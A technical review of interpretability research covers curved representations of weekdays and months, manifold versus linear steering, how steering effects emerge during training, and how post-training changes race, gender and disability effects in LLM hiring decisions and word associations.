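Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place weekdays and months on circles in calendar order, which fits a later theory that such circles come from word co-occurrence. To test whether models use the circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have these circles and still be unable to do arithmetic with days and months.

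They then changed the day represented inside the model. They trained a linear probe to map the activation at the weekday token to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), where k is the number of the day. They replaced this point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the prompt contains "Monday" and they substitute Friday's point, the answer to "two days from" should change from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this substitution shifted the model's preference towards the new answer almost as much as copying in a whole activation from a prompt that contained the new day, which shows that the circle at the weekday token causally affects the model's output.

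### Comparing distances along two curves

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether distances between activations match distances between outputs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32.

They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and averaged those of all prompts with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday, for example. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they did the same for the outputs, where each prompt gives eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. To measure how far apart two output distributions p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance,

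d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p(i) − √q(i))² ).

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common. If one distribution puts 90% on Wednesday and 10% on Thursday, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.63.

The distance along a curve is the sum of many small steps along it. Wurgaft and colleagues correlated distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve, then repeated the comparison using straight-line distances between the activations.

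| Task | Correlation for distances along the activation curve | Correlation for straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations for the curves are less impressive than they look, because both curves pass through the answers in the same order. Distances along both therefore grow as the answers get further apart, and they will correlate strongly if the steps are fairly even in size. The output distribution for age 10 may not overlap with those for 30 and 90, in which case both pairs would have a Hellinger distance of 1, yet the second pair is about four times as far apart along the output curve. It would be fairer to compare straight-line distances between activations with straight-line distances between outputs. For weekdays, the comparison also included interpolated points on both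 curves, so its result partly reflects the curves rather than the model.

### From Tuesday to Friday

The interventions are better evidence. Suppose we want to change the answer gradually from Tuesday to Friday. With a(Tue) and a(Fri) as the average activations for those answers, the straight path is

h(t) = (1 − t) a(Tue) + t a(Fri),

where t runs from 0 to 1. For the curved path, number the days so that Tuesday is 2 and Friday is 5, and let s(x) be the point on the curve at position x. Then h(t) = s(2 + 3t), which reaches Wednesday at t = 1/3 and Thursday at t = 2/3.

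The straight path from Tuesday to Friday misses both Wednesday and Thursday. If the days were evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius 1, the path's midpoint would be 0.22 from the centre, 0.8 from Wednesday and Thursday, 1.0 from Tuesday and Friday, and about 1.2 from the other three days. It therefore wouldn't closely resemble any of the days.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested every pair of weekdays in both directions, inserting 50 points from each path into 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the midpoint in some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any valid answer.

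They also measured how far the outputs were from the curve of ordinary outputs and added up these distances along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. In the other three tasks, the straight path's total was 2.6 to 3 times the curved path's.

The shape of the path may not explain all of this difference. On the curved path, the researchers changed only the 64 dimensions of each prompt's activation that they had used to fit the curve. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation, which also removed information specific to the prompt. Testing a straight path confined to the same 64 dimensions would show how much the shape matters.

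A second experiment worked backwards from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues picked 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce them, starting from the straight line and adjusting the path within 32 dimensions. For weekdays, the search used only the outputs as a guide, yet the path bent towards the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for the straight line. R² was about as high for months (0.75) and letters (0.78), but only 0.47 for ages. The searches for months, letters and ages also included a small penalty for changing the length of the activations, which may itself favour a curved path.

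The result also held for an arrangement the model had to learn from its prompt. The researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a long random walk over it. Distances along the fitted surface correlated with distances between outputs at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Moving an activation along one axis of the grid changed either the predicted row or the predicted column and barely affected the other.

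A similar test on a video model gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.06, but the researchers computed the "output" from distances between activations, which itself makes a close match more likely. The generated pictures are more informative. Along the curve, a car moved smoothly up a hill, while along the straight line it blurred and then jumped.

### A ring or seven separate states?

Whether the answers change smoothly depends on the layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted the same kind of curve at the weekday token in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the activation around the curve at a constant speed, the output changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and shifting quickly between days. They saw the same steps on Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts, but the change was smooth again when they intervened at the answer position in layer 28.

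Changes at layer 28 affect the output fairly directly because only a few layers follow it. After layer 2, the rest of the network can shrink some differences and enlarge others. A small step along the ring between two days changed the late activations 3.7 times as much as an equal step at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Position on the ring predicts which day comes next, but equal distances don't produce equal changes in output.

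The space between the days also seems to have little meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama for clock times, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

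The model then completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance off the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When the text expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring instead of towards the midpoint between the days.

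Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be an unusually poor candidate for a continuous representation because they are separate categories. Temperature and colour would be a fairer test because they vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) patches activations along temperature and colour paths in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, although it too constructs the paths by interpolating between averages.

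### The circle doesn't do the arithmetic

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating halfway around the circle of months.

Their evidence comes from patching between two kinds of prompt at layer 18. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched in the other direction, from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model answered 14. Patches into addition prompts gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March and would share a point on a circle of months, but they gave different numbers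 when patched into addition.

The circle for the answer became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had begun to form the answer at layer 18. The curve that Wurgaft and colleagues found in layer 28 therefore seems to describe how the model represents a finished answer, not how it computes one. This is consistent with the effect of writing a new day onto the circle, because a model can store the input on a circle and then convert that input to a number. But it is evidence against Engels and colleagues' view that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, although their study used different models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

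### Do angles predict side effects?

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied angles between seven behaviours closer to those that concern developers, including sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), refusal, hallucination and a preference for immediate reward. Raj computed a direction for each behaviour by averaging the difference between a model's activations for answers that showed it and answers that did not. Raj then tested whether the cosine between two directions predicts how steering one behaviour changes the other.

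Raj measured transfer, the change in a model's average probability of choosing one behaviour when it is steered towards another. If steering towards sycophancy raises the average probability of choosing a refusal from 0.50 to 0.53, the transfer from sycophancy to refusal is 0.03. Raj measured transfer for all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, making 1,176 measurements in total. The vector added to steer the model was always 20% as long as a typical activation in that layer.

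The rank correlation between cosine and transfer averaged 0.290 across the models and was between 0.214 and 0.372 in each. None of the other 5,039 ways of relabelling the seven behaviours gave as strong a correlation (p = 0.0002), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But when Raj ignored the signs of the cosine and the transfer, the correlation was 0.042 (p = 0.598). The angle gave a weak indication of whether a second behaviour would rise or fall, and almost none of how much it would change.

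The cosine between sycophancy and refusal is the same in both directions, but steering sycophancy may affect refusal more than steering refusal affects sycophancy. Some behaviours may also be easier to shift than others. The effects were small, averaging about 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and 0.006 to 0.016 elsewhere, so measurement noise probably weakened the correlation too.

Other results are also mixed. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares vectors derived from text and from images for the same concept. The cosine similarity between the two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with how well steering transferred between text and images, though the correlation varied widely between models. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), steering vectors in Qwen-3.5 9B had cosine similarities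 of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but did not affect the behaviour they were meant to change.

### Angles that account for later layers

Raj's directions describe how activations differ between examples, which isn't the same as how the later layers respond to a change. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, work with the response instead. Let J be the matrix that gives, on average over many texts, how fast each number in the final activations changes with each number in a middle one. Let u(w) be the vector that reads off the score of word w at the end. Then

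v(w) = Jᵀ u(w)

is the direction in the middle layer that raises the score of w fastest. Steering along v(s) with a fixed strength should change the score of another word w roughly in proportion to v(w) · v(s) / |v(s)|.

Murphy and Brostow steered 19 language models towards 300 words and compared the changes in the other words' probabilities with this formula's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.70, versus 0.01 to 0.04 when they shuffled the words. A formula of this kind follows from calculus for tiny changes in a single context. The experiment shows that it is still a useful approximation when J is averaged over contexts and the added vector is as long as a typical activation.

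The matrix J thus approximates the effect of all the later layers, which ordinary cosines ignore. In the hiring example, a researcher could compute the vector that most raises the score of "Yes" and take its dot product with a gender direction. The result would estimate how a shift along that direction changes the decision, which the cosine between "woman" and "competent" doesn't measure. This estimate would be an average over contexts, so it could miss a bias that appears only with certain prompts, such as those with details about the company.

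### What a test on social categories would need

In the weekday and month tasks, the items have a known order and the answer is always one of the seven days or twelve months. Race and religion have no agreed order. Six groups can form 60 different closed loops, and a researcher who tried enough of them might find one whose distances matched the outputs by chance. Comparing the distances between all pairs of groups, without fitting a curve, would be safer.

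Some social attributes, such as age, have an order, and researchers can rank first names by the share of women among the people who have them. But the output in Wurgaft and colleagues' age task is only a person's age. A test of discrimination would need the model to make a decision, such as rating the same application with different ages on it. If the geometry predicts the ratings, the distances between the ages' activations should match the distances between the distributions of ratings. Moving an activation along the curve from 30 to 60 should also take the rating through the values the model ordinarily gives at 40 and 50, even when the intervention is well before the final layers. If the ratings don't depend on age, there are no changes in them to predict, even if the curve is orderly.

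The points in between also need a meaning. A name shared by equal numbers of men and women is a natural intermediate case. There may be no such case between two religions, so a smooth path between them could be as artificial as one between Wednesday and Thursday.

No published study appears to have run this test on social categories. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts still to be tested. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses curved paths for behaviours without a fixed order, including power-seeking and rudeness, and finds the largest gains where the activations are most curved. This is evidence about how best to steer, but it doesn't test whether distances between groups predict decisions.

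The closest results on social groups give little support to the idea that distances and angles predict changes in output. Fuentes and Mueller report race and gender shifts in expertise score, but the evidence for these shifts is weak, and the output changed little with them. In Robbani's survey study, which did not require the groups to be ordered, patching did not have a larger effect where the match with real opinions was better.

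## Comparisons across training: when encoded associations begin to affect decisions

Researchers run the same tests on a series of checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training, to find out when an association began to affect the model's decisions and which stage of training was responsible. Tests on the finished model alone can't show this. Researchers also compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which has also learned to follow instructions and norms. If a group is decodable at one checkpoint but affects decisions only at a later one, encoding the group was not enough to produce that effect.

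These comparisons need an untrained model as a baseline. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows Pythia 1B, an open language model with published checkpoints, on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matched, less stereotyped one. The gender score was 57.8% before training and 57.5% after 512 steps. Someone who saw only the second figure might mistake it for a learned bias.

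### Readable from the start, but hard to steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. The tasks were controlled contrasts between answer formats, some with distracting cues or a strong pull towards another answer. None involved social groups. Xun took three measurements at each checkpoint:

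- how well a linear probe could read the target from the activations, as an AUC
- how well the model's own answer scores separated the same cases, also as an AUC
- how much the answer score changed when Xun added the probe's direction, at length 1, to the activations.

For the steering test, Xun repeated the edit with random directions of the same length and computed

z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects.

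The probe's AUC was at least 0.990 in every model from the first checkpoint, less than 1% of the way through training. The models' outputs took far longer to reflect what the probe detected, and steering never became reliable.

| Step | Output AUC, 2.8B | Steering z, 2.8B | Output AUC, 12B | Steering z, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.534 | −2.68 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.517 | −2.48 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
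| 8,000 | 0.621 | −0.91 | 0.561 | 2.49 |
| 32,000 | 0.791 | 0.72 | 0.752 | 1.04 |
| 143,000 | 0.968 | −0.56 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2. About two would fall outside that range by chance. Four of the five exceptions came in the first 2,000 steps and were negative, meaning that steering towards an answer made it less likely. The fifth, in the 12B model, was positive but had disappeared by step 16,000.

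The first of the two lags, between a readable representation and an output AUC above 0.9, lasted almost all of training in the 12B model. The second, between a readable representation and a steerable one, has no measured end, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable "before they become causal". Xun found no sign that larger models catch up faster. Two OLMo-2 models showed the same order of events more weakly.

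The probes' early success may not reflect much learning, because an untrained network also passes information about its input from layer to layer, and Xun did not test one. The steering results show that adding the probe's direction has little effect, but the model may still use what the probe reads. By the end of training, the 2.8B model's outputs separated the cases almost perfectly, so the network was using the relevant information in some form. Park and colleagues' objection to adding probe weights to activations also applies to these steering results.

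The relative size of the push also changed during training. In the 12B model, the typical component of an activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times that component at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun tried other strengths and found equally flat responses, which makes it less likely that the push was too weak.

Experiments using other methods have found that representations do come to affect a model's output during training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering checkpoints of a model called CrystalCoder towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then quickly became effective. Before that point, the model could already write angry text when prompted. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint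 on dialogues, then multiplied their steering vectors by 40 and added them in ten layers. The point in training at which steering starts to work may therefore depend on how strongly the model is steered.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated the effect of removing features instead of adding a direction. They trained one sparse autoencoder on several checkpoints together, so that they could follow the same feature through training. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, which is within the first 2% of training. For each feature, they then computed

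share at a checkpoint = size of its effect there / sum of its effects at all the checkpoints compared.

A feature for plural words for people, such as "students", had 2% of its measured influence on grammar at 1 billion training tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. A feature's causal role can therefore change long before training ends, although these shares don't show how large the effects were.

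### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest comparison of base and post-trained models. It tested 29 models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The CVs stated each candidate's gender and race (Black or White), and whether they reported a disability. A regression estimated how much each characteristic changed the log odds of being chosen, with qualifications held constant.

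Comparing the base and post-trained models in ten matched pairs isolates the effect of post-training. The percentages in the table, calculated from the coefficients, are the chances of being chosen over an otherwise identical rival.

| Characteristic | Base coefficient | Post-trained coefficient | Chance, base | Chance, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 50.6% | 53.2% |
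| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the effects before post-training were small. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic hiring prompts also favoured women and Black candidates.

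### Stronger preferences or fewer random choices?

The base models barely responded to qualifications either. On a measure of fit where 0 means the regression predicts nothing, the base models scored about 0 and the post-trained models scored 0.29. The small demographic effects in the base models may therefore reflect nearly random choices.

Suppose a post-trained model picks the woman 60% of the time when two candidates are otherwise identical. A base model with the same preference that picks at random three times out of four would choose her 52.5% of the time. On the log-odds scale, the measured preference would be 0.10 for the base model and 0.41 for the post-trained model. Post-training would appear to have quadrupled the preference for women, even though it had only stopped the random guessing.

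Guessing shrinks every coefficient, so it helps to compare the demographic effects with the effects of qualifications. In the ten pairs, post-training increased the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Dividing each demographic coefficient by the coefficient for a year of education or work experience shows what it was worth in those terms:

| Characteristic | Education, base | Education, post-trained | Experience, base | Experience, post-trained |
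|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +1.2 years | +1.3 years | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black | +0.9 years | +1.0 years | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled | −1.6 years | −0.9 years | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Measured this way, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank. The base coefficients for gender and race have standard errors of about a sixth and a quarter of their size, so the modest growth could be noise. Post-training did widen the absolute gap, which is what an applicant faces, but most of that increase could come from models choosing less randomly, without any change in how much a group counts relative to qualifications. Giving the base models worked examples in the prompt, so that they respond properly to the CVs, would make the comparison fairer.

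### What the layer-by-layer measure adds

Wang and colleagues also looked inside some of the models. They started with two White, male, non-disabled candidates and changed one label for the first candidate, for example to "disabled". At each layer ℓ, they compared the activations at the last token with and without the change:

effect(ℓ) = (h_changed(ℓ) − h_original(ℓ)) · (u(1) − u(2)),

where u(1) and u(2) are the read-out vectors for the answers "1" and "2". A positive value means that the label moves the activation towards choosing the first candidate. They averaged this over 1,770 pairs of candidates and subtracted the base model's result from the post-trained model's.

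In Olmo-3-32B, an open model whose post-training data is public, the differences were close to 0 in early layers. By the final layer, they were +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was the smallest but still positive (+0.049).

The final-layer figures do little to explain the decisions, because the measure there is close to the change in the answer scores. In the middle layers, the measure ignores the effect of later layers. Wang and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the decisions changed, so the shifts match the behaviour but do not show what causes it. Repeating the calculation for an extra year of experience would show whether post-training changed the demographic effects more than other effects.

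They suggest that the post-training data explains why disability fares worst. Of 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo-3, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race. Examples with arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This is a plausible cause, but testing it would require training a model on more balanced examples.

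### Unbiased answers and biased associations

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a different pattern in eight post-trained models. On a standard test of questions with too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly declined to pick a group 98% of the time. They then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each. With "Julia" and "Ben", for example, the score is

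bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit it − 1.

If both shares are 0.75, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. The models showed significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 matched all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black".

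In a second test, the models wrote profiles of two people and divided two roles between them. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a White candidate for an executive one. When it took both tests in one prompt, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. The design partly explains this link, because GPT-4 had just written down the associations and the decision closely resembled the word test. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. That may be why the surname study, which scored applicants individually against stated evidence, found almost no effect on decisions.

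Bai and colleagues also computed association scores from embeddings. The scores correlated with GPT-4's word associations at 0.36 across prompts and at 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. But the embeddings came from separate OpenAI models, so the correlation doesn't show that GPT-4's own geometry is related to its answers. All eight models in the study had already been through post-training, so the study can't show whether that stage left the associations unchanged or strengthened them.

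*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training reduced the model's agreement with explicit statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on word-association prompts, it raised the share of responses that made the same links from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. When the prompts used racially distinctive names instead of "black" and "white", the post-trained model's share was 38.5%.

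They propose that this happens because the post-trained model reads "black" and "white" as colours, so its safeguards against racial bias aren't triggered. To test this on the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied activations for the two words into a question asking whether a blank referred to race or colour. Activations from the post-trained model shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the base model shifted it slightly towards race. They then replaced the words' activations in the post-trained model with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". This lowered its rate of biased responses from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in early layers.

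The experiment is good evidence that the model's representation of these words affects its answers. It also makes the 91.4% harder to interpret as racial bias, since a link between the colour black and bad things need not be about people. Sun and colleagues count any association that readers could plausibly take as racial. Bai and colleagues' strongest racial results also came from the word "black", with smaller effects for African and Arab names.

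### Hidden associations or new links?

On one account, post-training hides associations that remain in the model. If so, the base model should already have them, and they should reappear where the safeguards don't apply. Sun and colleagues' results fit the first prediction, since the base model already leaned towards the biased answer. Gemma approved the mortgage applications at equal rates despite differences in its activations. This result would also fit the account if those differences affect ordinary decisions.

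Hiding alone can't explain why the word associations became stronger. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% is about a fourfold increase in log-odds, similar to the growth in the weights on qualifications in the hiring study. The models and tasks differ, but in both cases post-training may simply have made the answers more consistent.

Alternatively, post-training may build new links between a person's group and the decision. The advantage for Black candidates gives this some support. In past field experiments, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, so a hidden copy of human prejudice would be expected to favour White candidates. Gadhia and Hoyle (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a related change in OLMo 3. When their prompts gave a person's occupation and education but not their gender,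 each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person female.

However, all three demographic effects in the hiring study already had the same sign in the base models, so post-training looks more like strengthening weak links than creating new ones. A year of experience raised the log odds by 0.0016 more for women than for men in the base models, and by 0.0226 more after post-training. A general strengthening would not fully account for this change, because the difference grew about 14-fold while the weight on experience itself only quadrupled. But this is weak evidence for a new link, since it is one of 15 such comparisons between groups and qualifications and the base estimate is very imprecise.

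Both accounts could be right for different tasks. GPT-4 tended to give Black candidates the lower-status job when dividing two jobs between two people. The post-trained models in the hiring study favoured Black candidates when comparing detailed CVs that stated race. A safeguard learned in post-training might respond to an explicit racial label in a hiring decision but not to a request to pair up words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer lowers some of the word-association scores, so the same weights can give more or less biased answers depending on whether the model reasons first.

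To distinguish these accounts, researchers could patch the component that encodes a group, at its natural size, in a base model and its post-trained version. They would measure each effect relative to the effect of patching in an extra year of experience, so that random choices don't distort the result. If the link between the component and decisions is new, the component should have a relative effect only in the post-trained model. If post-training hides an old link, the component should already have an effect in the base model, and the effect should return in the post-trained model when researchers hold the later layers' responses to the group fixed.
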